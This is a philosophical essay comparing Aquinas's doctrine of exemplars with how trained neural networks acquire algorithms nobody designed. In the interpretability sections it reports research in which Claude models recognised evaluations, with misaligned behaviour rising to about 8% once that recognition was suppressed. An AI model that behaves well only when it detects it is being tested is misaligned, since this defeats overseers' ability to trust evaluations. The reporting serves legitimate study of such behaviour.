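The physician warms the patient and leaves the rest to the patient's body, so he relies on a process he does not carry out, just as a critic might say she does. Aristotle says that warmth may be a part of health or may only lead to a part of it, perhaps through several further steps, and he does not require the physician to perform each step himself.

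The two chains of reasoning differ near the start. The physician begins with an account of what health is, which Aristotle calls the form in the physician's soul. Even if the physiology is wrong, the physician has a definite idea of the state the patient's body should reach. The developer begins with the answers she wants. Several procedures would fit the description "a general method of adding", and she goes straight from that description to weight decay without considering any of them.

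She could repair the chain by putting a particular procedure in the second row, as the developer does when holding attention constant to get a network that takes midpoints. Her reasoning would then include the form of the algorithm as a step, as the physician's includes the form of health.

### The helmsman and the carpenter

Perhaps we shouldn't expect one person to know everything. In *Physics* II.2, Aristotle says that the helmsman, who knows the form of the helm, and the carpenter, who knows the wood, both have an art that governs the material. He adds that a smith needs to know bronze, and a doctor sinew, only well enough to understand what it is for.

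On this model, a company that orders a translation system might be the helmsman. Its staff know what a good translation reads like, and the developer knows about architectures, data and computers. Neither would need to know everything the other knows.

Aristotle's division of labour, however, works only if the helmsman tells the carpenter what form the helm should have. If he said only that the ship should turn when he pushes, the carpenter would have to work out the form himself. A customer who asks for good translations likewise specifies only the result. The developer does not work out the procedure either, but supplies examples and a loss, and gradient descent produces the procedure. The customer knows what the system is for and the developer knows what went into it, but neither knows how it translates.

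An interpretability researcher comes to the network later than either of them, like someone who takes apart a finished helm to see how it works.

### Two people who know the same house

In the eighth article of Question 14 of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas compares an architect with someone who learns about a house by looking at it after it is built. The architect's knowledge comes before the house and is the measure of it, while the observer's knowledge comes afterwards and is measured by the house. Aquinas uses the comparison to explain how natural things stand between God's knowledge, which causes them, and ours, which we get from them.

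We can use the idea of a measure to tell which kind of knowledge someone has. If a house has seven windows but the architect planned eight, the builders made a mistake, whereas a visitor who reports eight windows in the same house is the one mistaken.

This test applies to the dispute over modular addition. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found midpoints where earlier researchers had described multiplication, they concluded that the description was wrong. Nobody suggested that the networks had multiplied incorrectly. The researchers are therefore in the position of visitors, because their description of the procedure is judged by whether it matches what the network does.

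Developers judge a network's answers by what they already know. If a network trained to add modulo 113 gave 8 as the sum of 3 and 4, its developers would say that the network was wrong, because they know how to add. A developer's knowledge is therefore the standard for her network's behaviour, as an architect's plan is the standard for a house. But she has to learn the network's procedure by examining it, as a visitor learns the layout of the house.

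### Practical and speculative knowledge

A visitor may know a house better than its architect does, but that knowledge would not give the visitor an exemplar of it, as Aquinas explains in the third article of *Question Three*. He asks there whether ideas belong only to practical knowledge, and distinguishes four ways of knowing a thing.

| Kind of knowledge | Aquinas's example | A counterpart for networks |
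|---|---|---|
| Actually practical | An artist thinks out a form and intends to put it into matter | An engineer designs an architecture that she is about to build |
| Virtually practical | An artist thinks out a form and knows how to make the work, but does not intend to | An engineer works out how to set an adder's weights by hand and leaves the plan in a drawer |
| Speculative, about something the knower could make | A craftsman thinks about the genus and properties of a house | A researcher classifies a network's procedure as trigonometric |
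| Speculative, about something the knower cannot make | A person thinks about natural things | A researcher describes a mechanism that nobody knows how to produce on purpose, which is only a rough parallel |

Aquinas requires a maker to consider together everything a house needs to exist. The craftsman in the third row does not meet this requirement, because he is considering features that can be separated only in thought, such as the house's genus, which nobody can build by itself.

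The sixteenth article of Question 14 describes the difference as one of direction. Making applies a form to matter. A builder who defines a house goes the other way, dividing the composite thing into its general principles. Most interpretability research goes this way too. Researchers start with a finished network, separate it into parts and try to say in general terms what the parts do.

Aquinas's texts do not entirely agree about plans that nobody carries out. In the earlier *Question Three*, he says that a form can be called an exemplar if something could be made in imitation of it, even if nothing ever is. In the later *God's Ideas*, he reserves the word for things that God makes at some time. The engineer with a plan in her drawer already has an exemplar according to *Question Three*, but according to *God's Ideas* she will have one only if she builds the network.

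According to both texts, she has no exemplar of a network if it already existed when she got the idea from it. Aquinas remarks that we often come to know causes through their effects, so what makes us know a thing need not be what makes it exist.

A researcher's knowledge can explain why she kept a network without explaining why the network has its procedure. If she examines ten networks, finds that one uses a procedure she understands, and deletes the others, the one she keeps had its procedure before she looked. If she instead decides on the procedure first and trains new networks until an inspection finds it, her idea works like the painter's idea of foam, because she is testing for the form she wants. Interpretability can supply the test, and the discovered algorithm can become the exemplar of a later network.

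### From a description to a plan

A form that someone has learned from one thing can guide the making of another. For example, a visitor who has measured a house thoroughly can go home and build one like it. Aquinas says in *Question Three* that the practical intellect sometimes gets its forms from things, as when an artist sees a work of art and conceives a form for a work of his own. He also says that a practical idea adds to a speculative one only a relation to an operation, so the content can stay the same.

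But he does need to have measured the house thoroughly. "It has a pitched roof and a big kitchen" may be true and still useless as a plan. Similarly, "it puts the numbers on circles" leaves out which circles the network uses, how it combines two positions and how it turns the result into an answer.

People now have all of this for modular addition. In 2023 the physicist Andrey Gromov published formulas for the weights of a simple two-layer network that adds in this way, so an engineer could set the weights without training the network. She would have the form in mind beforehand, intend the network to imitate it, and use her understanding of it to set each weight. Training might produce very similar weights without the developer having any of this in mind. The same form can come from art in one case and not in another, as with health in Aristotle.

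A plan does not have to describe accurately the thing that suggested it. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that the Clock never occurs in practice, then the account of Nanda and colleagues is partly false of the network they studied, but an engineer could still build a Clock from it. Similarly, a traveller's inaccurate drawing of a foreign house can be an excellent plan for a new one, and it becomes an exemplar when somebody builds a house that matches it.

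The engineer may also want to leave out the noise, which made up much of what Nanda and colleagues found in their main network. Aquinas allows for such deliberate departures when he discusses works that imitate their model imperfectly. He says the maker's idea is then the model's form taken in a certain proportion, rather than the form exactly as it is. Her exemplar would be the cleaner procedure she intended.

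### An edited language model

Nobody can yet write out the weights of a large language model by hand, but researchers can change parts of one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Purvi Goel, Wes Gurnee, Rowan Wang and Joshua Batson asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

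The researchers traced part of the cause to features associated with harm and a feature associated with refusal, which together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. When the researchers suppressed the refusal feature alone, accuracy rose to 93%, or 120 questions. They ask readers to treat results of this kind like preliminary findings from a laboratory meeting.

Before they made this change, the researchers had a definite idea of how the altered mechanism should work, with the model's attention reaching the correct answer as it did when nobody mentioned harm. They took this form from the model itself, much as Aquinas's artist takes a form from a work he has seen, and they meant the altered model to imitate it. They seem to have supplied an exemplar for this mechanism, though a partial one, because they left the rest of the model as training had made it.

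The case is a weaker example than building a house for two reasons. The researchers changed the model's activity while it was running, not its weights, so the effect lasted only while they suppressed the feature. They also made the change to check their explanation, not to get a model that would help people do harm, so by Aquinas's standard their final aim was speculative. But they could only check the explanation by producing a particular change, so they still set out to make the altered mechanism.

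Another edit shows that an effective change may require little understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When an Anthropic team subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team knew what the pattern was associated with and what happened without it. That is enough for a useful intervention, but it is closer to knowing that the remedy helped Callias than to knowing how the mechanism works.

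### Where interpretability stands

A builder's knowledge of a whole language model would have to include everything the model needs to work as it does, and nobody is close to that. Some leading research teams no longer make it their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly useful problems. Neel Nanda, who had worked out the adding network's algorithm, co-wrote the announcement.

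Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, by separating them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives more attention to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model behaved badly in a particular case. An investigator can sometimes explain one such case without knowing how the rest of the model works, just as a surveyor can explain a crack in a wall without drawing up plans for the house.

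Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to turn a pattern of activity into a written description and another to turn the description back into activity. The training rewards them when the reconstruction matches the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activity reflected that it was being tested, though its answers did not mention this.

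The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor internal activity directly, because newer models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words. But such a description is not a plan in Aquinas's sense, because an engineer who read that a model was treating a question as a test would not know how to build a mechanism that did so. The second language model can produce activity from the description, but it is also a trained network whose procedure nobody wrote.

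The most hopeful recent evidence concerns individual SwiGLU units, which Shazeer had introduced without being able to say why they worked. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of these units have one main job, counting a unit's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he could not yet explain 2–4%. He warns that the figures depend on what one counts as a single job. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, likewise found that people can describe such units concisely and predict when they will be active. This research explains what many of the units do, but not why networks that have them learn better.

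The form of a learned algorithm depends on how its units work together, so even a correct description of every unit would be like a list of a house's bricks and beams. Cammarata and his colleagues study some of the connections between units, but a builder would need to know them all.

Researchers can also find an algorithm that is not there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It tested so many small regions that some appeared to respond by chance, and it did not correct for this.

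Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned no algorithm for the explanations to describe. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against definite alternatives. Building a network from the explanation would not replace these tests. An engineer who built a Clock that added correctly would show that the Clock is a way to add, but not that any trained network adds that way.

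## Data, the training process and God as sources of the form

When the training process produces an algorithm that nobody planned, the data may already have contained that algorithm in some way. If Aquinas is right about God, God also knew it in advance. The data, the training process and God could each be the source of the form in a different sense, but only some kinds of source are exemplars.

### Copying something you have not read

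Aquinas says in *Question Three* that a form outside the artist is the plan of his work if he imitates it in making the work. A sitter's face is such a form for a portrait painter. A language model's training data is also outside its developers, and they want the model's writing to resemble it, so the data looks like a promising exemplar.

However, no developer has read all of the training data. A large language model may learn from trillions of words, and someone reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion. If Meinert is right that an outside exemplar affects the product only through an idea in the artist's mind, a text that no developer has read cannot be the developers' exemplar.

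Metal casting is a difficult case for this view. Suppose a founder takes a mould from a marble statue in a dark storeroom and pours bronze into it. He has never seen the statue's face, but the bronze has the same nose as the marble, and he meant it to match. This seems to satisfy Aquinas's definition, because the bronze imitates a form through the intention of an agent who set the end himself. His case is also stronger than that of the diner who orders the soup of the day, because he intends to copy a particular thing that already exists.

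Meinert could reply that the founder's own exemplar is only the general idea of a copy of that statue, and that the nose comes from the contact between plaster and marble. Aquinas seems to be thinking of artists who look at their models, but his definition doesn't clearly exclude the founder. Developers can therefore reasonably argue that they intend a model to write like its training data, even though they haven't read most of it.

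The training data might be an outside exemplar of how a language model's writing reads and still leave open how the model produces it. Casting a bronze copy of a marble statue has the same limit. The mould takes the shape of the statue's surface, but the marble is solid and the bronze is usually hollow, and nothing about the marble determines how thick the bronze will be. Training a model to predict text similarly compares its predictions with the words that actually come next.

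Developers want a model to reproduce something more general than the exact text of its training data, such as grammar or a good way of answering questions. A model that could only recite the data would be a failure. Developers choose which texts to include to serve these aims. To that extent the general form is already in their minds, and the data is their way of getting it into the network.

### The text or the thinking behind it

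People wrote most of the training text, and they were thinking when they wrote it. Perhaps a network that learns to produce similar text learns to think in similar ways. Its procedure would then have existed in human minds before training, even if not in the developers' minds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, describes text as the shadow of the writer's thoughts. He says a language model has to model those thoughts to predict the next word. Blake, who quotes this description on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how we know that the shadow contains enough information to reconstruct the thoughts.

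In *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that predicting human text is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if a network did it by thinking like one. For example, a journalist can read a football score off the scoreboard, but a network predicting the journalist's report has to work out a likely score from the preceding paragraphs.

A commenter on the post objects that human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, and that the unlimited version of this task is about as general and difficult as a language model's. If so, the difficulty of predicting text gives us little reason to expect networks to think differently from people, and no reason to expect them to think the same way.

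Experiments with simpler data provide better evidence. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them by the force of gravity. A network trained on the positions of planets could learn something like Kepler's geometry or Newton's law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that a transformer trained on orbits did not recover the law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that the predictions were highly accurate, and that the forces did not appear even with up to 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of data a transformer processes). Vafa and colleagues also concluded that a network trained on the board game Othello tended to rely on rules of thumb instead of the state of the board.

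Gravity produces the positions of planets somewhat as thinking produces text. The transformer matched the positions without learning the law of gravity, so a network can closely imitate a product without imitating the process that made it.

Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which researchers did recover Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits. Those researchers already had part of the physics in mind and built Newton's laws of motion into the network's architecture, so their own idea helps to explain why the law emerged. *From Kepler to Newton* likewise looks for the cause of the transformer's failure in its inductive biases, the tendencies toward certain kinds of solution that a network's design gives it.

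Some language models do not do arithmetic the way schoolbooks teach it. Children learn from these books to add column by column and carry the 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave this explanation but added in another way. The three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied represented numbers on a helix, which schoolbooks do not teach, and the helix also affected how they subtracted, multiplied and divided.

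The data may therefore have been an outside exemplar of the explanation but not of the calculation. Developers wanted Claude 3.5 Haiku to write as knowledgeable people do, and such people often mention carrying when they explain a sum. But the developers did not give it a method of adding. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models learn their own strategies, which "arrive inscrutable to us".

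In other cases a network may well learn the method that its texts describe. Whether the method counts as its exemplar depends on why the texts were in the training data. A developer might write ten thousand worked sums because she wants the network to learn to carry digits, and then test whether it does. She has the form in mind, and the sums are her means of reproducing it. If the same sums were among billions of pages she had collected for another purpose, the network might learn to carry just as well, but she would not have intended it to.

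### Training on another network's answers

In distillation, developers train one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, often to get a smaller network that performs nearly as well. Unlike a collection of texts, the teacher has a learned algorithm, which is the right kind of thing for the student to imitate.

In the simplest form of distillation, training compares only the student network's outputs with the teacher's. A teacher that adds by taking midpoints gives the same correct answers as one that multiplies positions, so a student could learn to add from either without acquiring its method. Even if the student acquired the teacher's algorithm, that likeness alone would not make the teacher's algorithm the student's exemplar, just as a son's likeness to his father does not make the father's form the son's exemplar.

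The developers, not the teacher network, set the purpose of distillation. If they want the student to work the way the teacher does, and not merely give the same answers, the teacher's algorithm could be an outside exemplar. They can pursue this by training the student to match some of the teacher's internal activity as well as its outputs. They would then be like a founder who copies a statue using a mould of its surface and part of its inside.

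This would give the student's algorithm an exemplar, but it would not explain where the teacher's algorithm came from. If the teacher learned it from ordinary data, the original question applies to the teacher.

### Training as an instrument

Perhaps the developers should look to the training process instead of the data. A carpenter's saw is not like a bench, but nobody concludes from this that the bench has no exemplar. Aquinas discusses instruments in *Whether the sacraments are the cause of grace?*, an article of the *Summa Theologiae* about how physical things such as water can have spiritual effects.

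Aquinas distinguishes principal causes from instruments. A principal cause works by the power of its own form, and its effect resembles that form, as when fire makes something else hot. An instrument works because a principal cause moves it, and the effect resembles the principal cause. For example, a couch resembles the art in the craftsman's mind rather than the axe used to make it.

An instrument must still do something of its own. Aquinas considers a man who presents a leaden coin and receives a hundred pounds because the king has commanded it. The coin does nothing to produce the money, so it is only a sign of the king's command. An axe is a real instrument because it makes a couch through its own action of cutting.

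Gradient descent fits this description well. Its own action is to calculate slopes and change weights so that the loss falls. Nothing in that action is specific to translation or arithmetic. When developers supply pairs of sentences and a suitable loss, it makes a translator by lowering the loss, as the axe makes a couch by cutting.

A training run can still count as an instrument even if it continues all night while the developers sleep, unlike an axe, which stops when the craftsman puts it down. Decaen (2015), in *An Inductive Study of the Notion of Equivocal Causality in St. Thomas*, notes that Aquinas also treats an animal's seed as an instrument of the parent, and a seed works without the parent's continued attention.

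Decaen adds that an instrument makes the action of its user more definite. A carpenter can do with a saw what he could not do with his bare hands, and tools are not interchangeable, as anyone who has used the wrong kind of wrench knows. Some features of a product therefore depend on the instrument. For example, a sawn edge is smoother than one cut with an axe, even if the carpenter never thought about the difference.

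A child with a drawing toy seems to show that an instrument can also produce a whole form that its user has not conceived. She puts a toothed wheel inside a toothed ring, places a pen in a hole in the wheel and rolls the wheel around the ring. If the ring has 96 teeth and the wheel has 36, she will draw a figure with eight points. With a 40-tooth wheel, the figure will have twelve. She can draw either figure without knowing in advance what it will look like.

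Aquinas would not say that the form of the figure passed from the child through the toy. Decaen explains that, for Aquinas, a form exists only incompletely in the instrument that transmits it. While the carpenter saws, the form of the bench is in the saw much as a place is in a body moving towards it. The form is on its way from the carpenter's mind to the wood. Decaen also relies on the principle that nothing can give what it does not have in any way. If the form was never in the mind of the person using the instrument, it cannot have passed from there to the product.

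The toy's designer is a better candidate. He may have known the rule that connects the teeth to the points, and may even have chosen the wheels to give attractive figures. Someone who buys a loom with a pattern built into it is like the child, since the pattern was in the mind of whoever designed the mechanism. But the engineers who developed gradient descent designed a general way of reducing errors, and did not build the Clock or the Pizza into it.

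The account of instruments therefore supports the developers' claim that gradient descent carried out their intention to make an adder, even though gradient descent cannot intend anything. But the account does not show that the developers supplied the adder's procedure. That procedure must depend on what the optimizer, the examples, the architecture and the starting weights contributed by their own natures, though none of these is an adder.

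### Causes that lack the form they produce

Equivocal causes, which produce something they are not, take their name from the theory of words. Decaen gives "bat" as an example of a word with two unrelated meanings, the animal and the baseball club. The names of equivocal causes work like "healthy", which has different but connected meanings. We call an animal healthy, and we also call weather healthy because it helps to keep animals healthy.

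The sun was Aquinas's main example. Ancient astronomers thought the heavenly bodies could not undergo changes of quality, so the sun could not be hot in the way that a fire is hot, although it could still heat a stone. Aquinas concluded that the sun has something corresponding to heat, and that we can call it hot only in a different sense. By contrast, a fire that heats a stone is a univocal cause, because the fire and the stone are hot in the same sense.

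Aquinas often says that an equivocal cause has the form of its effect in a higher way. Decaen points out that this is hard to see in several of Aquinas's examples. Medicine causes health without being healthy. It has only a power to bring about the right order in a body, as does the rubbing with which Aristotle's physician warms a patient. Decaen suggests that medicine may still surpass the healthy patient in one respect, because it can pass on health and the patient cannot. He admits that it would often be less confusing here to say that the cause has the form in a different way.

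The example of the sun depends on obsolete astronomy, so Decaen offers modern ones. Heat turns melting ice into water without raising its temperature, and an electric current can magnetize iron. He presents these only as suggestions, and a physicist might explain them in terms that make the cause and the effect more alike. But they show that an equivocal cause need not be mysterious.

A builder is also an equivocal cause, because the house in his mind has no bricks. Unlike the sun, he has thought out the house and intended the building to match it. So only some equivocal causes have exemplars of their effects. This is why Aquinas does not treat the form *from which* a thing gets its own form as an exemplar. The sun can be an adequate cause of heat without containing a pattern that the heat imitates.

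A training set-up can be an adequate cause of a learned algorithm in the same way. Decaen quotes a passage from Aquinas's commentary on the *Metaphysics* about causes that contain beforehand only a part of the product's form, or a part of a part. Training a network on modular addition fits this description, because several sources each contribute something to the finished procedure and none contains all of it. The list of correct sums has a circular structure, attention gives the network a way to multiply, and the random starting weights contain a little of every frequency.

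Saying that a training set-up produces an adder because it has an adder-producing power explains nothing until somebody describes how the power works. Molière mocked the same kind of explanation through a medical student who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A study by He and colleagues described how the power works for one kind of network by showing how frequencies compete during training. Nobody has an equally complete account of how a large language model acquires its procedures. Calling the set-up an equivocal cause means that we need not look for a plan of the algorithm inside it, but researchers still have to find out what it contributes.

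Decaen's discussion of architects suggests a bolder reply for developers. He holds that an architect works from a universal idea of a house, which lets him adapt each design to the land, the workers' skills and the owner's budget. The architect's art therefore contains, in a unified way, all the different houses he might build. A developer could claim that her art likewise contains every algorithm her methods might produce, including those she has never thought of.

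The comparison would help the developer if her art contained the algorithms as an architect's art contains houses. An architect can think out a house before he builds it because he understands how walls, roofs and rooms go together. Until recently, nobody could think out the Clock algorithm by reflecting on gradient descent, and developers could get it only as a result of training. Their art contained the Clock roughly as a physician's skill in rubbing contains the patient's health, which is enough to make them a cause of the Clock but not the source of its exemplar.

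### God's idea of each thing

Aquinas did not think causes like the sun could be the whole explanation. In *Whether the exemplar cause is anything besides God?* he argues that natural things have determinate forms, and that we must trace them to the divine wisdom that devised the order of the universe. On this view, the sun and the medicine can lack exemplars of their effects because God has them.

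A learned algorithm is far more specific than "heat" or "health", so it matters how detailed God's ideas are. In the eighth article of *Question Three*, Aquinas concludes that God has an idea of every individual thing, because God causes its matter as well as its form. He says Plato's ideas stopped at species partly because they caused only forms.

One objection in the article is that many individuals come about by chance, so nobody planned them and there cannot be ideas of them. Aquinas replies that nothing is chance to God, who knows everything beforehand. In *God's Providence*, a question of the *Summa Theologiae*, he gives the example of a master who sends two servants to the same place without telling either about the other, so that the meeting surprises them but not him.

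The frequencies in an adding network could be a product of chance. According to *Of God and His Creatures*, a translation of the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, a chance event arises when two or more causes coincide and bring about something that nobody intended. In the network, the sums that a developer chose coincide with random starting weights. If Aquinas is right, God foresaw the resulting frequencies.

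In other articles of *Question Three*, Aquinas says that God has ideas of accidents, so the doctrine covers a learned algorithm even though it is a feature of a machine and not a substance like a horse. God also has ideas of things he could make but never will, though Aquinas calls these ideas "in a certain sense, indeterminate" because God has not willed that the things exist. These would include ideas of all the algorithms that training might have produced but did not.

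Aquinas holds that evil has no exemplar in God, because evil is a lack of form and a lack cannot imitate anything. A network might add every pair of numbers correctly except 17 and 50. A theist who follows Aquinas would say that God has an exemplar of the network's procedure, including whatever it actually does with that pair, but not of its failure to be correct, because the failure has no positive form of its own.

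Every form has an exemplar except this one, which is not really a form at all. A theist can therefore accept Aquinas's requirement that some agent have a prior likeness of any form that does not arise by chance, and hold that God had this likeness even when the developers did not.

Developers do not become the designers of a form they produced merely because an exemplar of it exists in another mind, such as God's. God also knows the form of every oak, mule and snowflake, and God's knowledge of the oak does not make the forester its designer.

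In *God's Providence*, Aquinas compares God with a king. It is fitting for a king to have ministers who carry out his plans, but having no plan for what they do would be a defect in him. In Aquinas's view, practical knowledge is more perfect when it is more detailed, because people act on particular things. God governs lower creatures through higher ones, but he has a plan for even the smallest effect. A developer who leaves the weights to gradient descent is more like a king who tells his ministers to make the country prosperous and never learns what laws they have passed.

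Perhaps she shares in God's plan by carrying it out. Aquinas places human planning under God's providence, as a particular cause under a universal one. But with respect to the algorithm, she would then be like the axe, which helps produce a form that is in someone else's mind. Unlike the axe, she has purposes of her own, and she is a maker in the full sense of the features she intends. The algorithm's other features would come about through her work, but their exemplar would not be in her mind.

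### Evolution as a parallel

Nobody seems to have worked out this theological answer for neural networks, but Davison (2018) has done so for evolution in *“He Fathers-Forth Whose Beauty Is Past Change,” but “Who Knows How?”*. Aquinas thought that God made the first lion directly and that later lions received their form from earlier ones. Davison asks how lions came to have a likeness to an idea in God's mind if they evolved from animals that were not lions.

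Davison rejects two quick solutions. One is to give up divine exemplars. The Protestant writer Jan Lever proposed this in 1958 because he thought that ideas of fixed kinds were incompatible with changing species. Davison objects that a God who creates from nothing must be the source of the forms of things as well as their matter. The other is to say only that providence brought about whatever evolved. Davison agrees that providence extends to chance events, but thinks creatures also have natures and ways of acting that we should try to understand.

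The second warning applies equally to networks. If Aquinas is right, God knew that certain networks with constant attention would learn the Pizza, but anyone who wants to know why they learned it still has to study attention. Davison cites Aquinas's view that God and a natural cause each produce the whole effect in their own way, rather than each producing part of it. An explanation in terms of weight decay or attention therefore does not compete with one in terms of God.

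Davison's positive answer begins with God's ideas of individuals. If these are primary, species can change gradually and have blurred boundaries without conflicting with God's ideas, because God knows each animal and also knows what it has in common with others. This would remove one difficulty about modular addition, where researchers disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms or two versions of one. God would not need to classify a particular network's algorithm before having an idea of that network.

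Davison then considers convergent evolution, in which unrelated or distantly related species independently develop similar features. Marsupials evolved in isolation in Australia, but some of them resemble moles, mice or wolves. These marsupials are much more closely related to one another than to the animals they resemble. Dolphins, fish and the extinct ichthyosaurs developed similar shapes because they had to move through water.

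Mathematics explains some of these similarities. A bee needs to divide a space into cells with no gaps, using little wax. Davison says that the simplest repeating cells have a triangle, a parallelogram or a hexagon as their cross-section. Rows of triangles or parallelograms can slip past one another, while hexagons hold each other in place. He argues that this arrangement was a possibility within the created world before evolution arrived at it. He suggests that creatures come to resemble God partly through such possibilities, since God is the author of nature's basic structure.

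Scholars disagree about how much of evolution works like this. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if we could replay the history of life, quite different creatures would evolve. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, thinks that many of the same solutions would evolve again. Davison mostly agrees with Conway Morris, but suspects that Gould is right about details such as the colour of our eyes and the number of our fingers.

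Researchers can retrain a small network, whereas biologists cannot replay the history of life. When Nanda and colleagues did so, the network used angles in every run, but the frequencies changed. In Davison's terms, the angles are like a dolphin's streamlined shape, and the frequencies are like its eye colour. A theist who adopts his account could say that the network found a structure that addition already had, and that this structure ultimately has its source in God.

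The parallel is less exact in other respects. Developers choose the task, and the circular structure of modular addition comes with it, so they contribute more to the result than anyone did to the dolphin's shape, since nobody chose the oceans in order to get dolphins. Even so, the developers need not have known that circles would appear. Language models also provide less evidence of convergence, since researchers have described different methods of addition in different models. Where learned algorithms do converge on a structure, the model's architecture may be a cause as well as the task.

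### A reply without divine ideas

Someone who does not believe in God, or who believes in God but not in divine ideas, will deny that every determinate form needs an exemplar. Aquinas argues against one such view, that everything happens by chance. In an article of the *Summa Theologiae* (reproduced on New Advent), he observes that natural things always or nearly always act for the best, and takes this as a sign that something directs them. He compares the world to a well-ordered house, in which a visitor can recognise the intention of the person who arranged it.

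The critic can cite a trained network as a counterexample. An interpretability researcher who examines a network trained to add finds an orderly procedure, but she would be wrong to infer that the developers had it in mind. Gradient descent produced it through a long series of small corrections. Order can therefore exist without an exemplar in the mind of the nearest intelligent cause.

The theist can answer that the developers did intend the network to add, so its order reveals an intention, though only a general one. The critic can accept this but might add that the intention explains why the network gives correct answers, while the other causes explain its procedure. She might conclude that once researchers have found all of these causes, nothing will be left for God's idea to explain.

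A theist who follows Aquinas would say that the data and the training process leave something to explain, because they depend on an order that the developers did not create. Addition modulo 113 was circular before anyone trained a network to do it. A critic may reply that it could not have been otherwise, so no mind had to make it so. They then disagree about whether mathematical truths and the order of nature need a foundation in a divine intellect, and examining more networks will not settle that.

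The critic can also agree with Empedocles that nature works by necessity, rather than with the Epicureans that everything happens by chance. Gradient descent follows a fixed rule, and its results can be regular because the rule and the circumstances are regular. She can still believe in human exemplars, since people think out forms and set ends for themselves, so in her view a builder's house has an exemplar although an oak has none.

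She would likewise say that a learned algorithm its developers never thought of has causes, which researchers can sometimes trace, but no exemplar. The theist believes that it has an exemplar in God. Neither has to say that the developers supplied one.

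## Makers' intentions in current theories of artifacts

Contemporary philosophers of artifacts seldom mention divine ideas, but many still think the human maker's idea determines what an artifact is. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, calls such theories author-intention-based. An author here is anyone responsible for creating the thing, such as its inventor, designer or builder.

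Amie Thomasson's theory comes closest to Aquinas's account of exemplars. In *Realism and Human Kinds*, Thomasson (2003) argues that an object is a cup only if it results from a largely successful intention to make a cup. To have this intention, the maker needs a substantive concept of a cup (an idea of which features make something a cup) and must try to give the object those features. The same holds for every other kind of artifact.

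### The first maker of a new kind

Thomasson arrives at this theory by rejecting two simpler ones. The first classifies artifacts by what they can do, which wrongly implies that a broken screwdriver is not a screwdriver and that a metal snow sledge shaped like a wok is a wok. The second classifies them by what their makers wanted them to do. It avoids both mistakes, but it wrongly excludes boats built purely for show, which their makers may never want to see in the water. The relevant features can therefore concern a thing's structure, appearance or history as well as its use.

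The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed that a chair is anything someone successfully makes intending it to be the same kind of thing as existing chairs. Thomasson objects that the maker of the first knife had no existing knives to refer to. Bloom himself described a madman who makes a tiny pile of dirt and declares it a chair. The madman meant to make one of the things people call chairs, and he is satisfied with the result, but he has not made a chair because his idea of a chair is wrong.

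The first maker of a new kind of artifact has no earlier examples, so what counts as one depends on her concept. Thomasson imagines someone who says she is making a "whitzool" and, when asked what that is, can only reply that it is one of these. Unless she is joking, we would suspect she is just playing about. A real inventor has a standard for success. According to Koslicki, Thomasson compares her to a parent naming a child, who cannot be mistaken about what the name is. Likewise, the inventor cannot be wrong about what it takes to be a whitzool, though she can be wrong about whether she has produced one.

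On Thomasson's account, a maker need not have a complete plan at the start. Her ideas can develop as she experiments, provided that at some stage of the work she has a concept by which to judge the final product. This is close to Renemann's reading of Suárez, on which the exemplar takes shape along with the work. A researcher who works out a network's procedure only after training has finished does not meet this standard, but she may meet it if she discovers the procedure halfway through and steers the rest of the training towards it.

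Success can also be partial. A potter who makes a roughly cup-shaped object that leaks through a gap has made a bad cup, but if the clay flies off the wheel, she has not made a cup at all. Likewise, a program that mistranslates idioms is a poor translator, but a network that still outputs random words after training is not a translator.

### Whether "a network that predicts text" is substantive enough

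The developers of a language model can describe what they intend to make more specifically than "one of these". They want a network that takes a passage and assigns a high probability to the next word. They can also judge their success by testing the trained network on text they kept out of its training.

Their concept also covers structure. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an architecture as defining a hypothesis class, the set of all functions that networks with that structure could compute with different weights. Training selects one function from the class. "A transformer that predicts text" therefore means some function in a definite class that predicts text outside its training data well.

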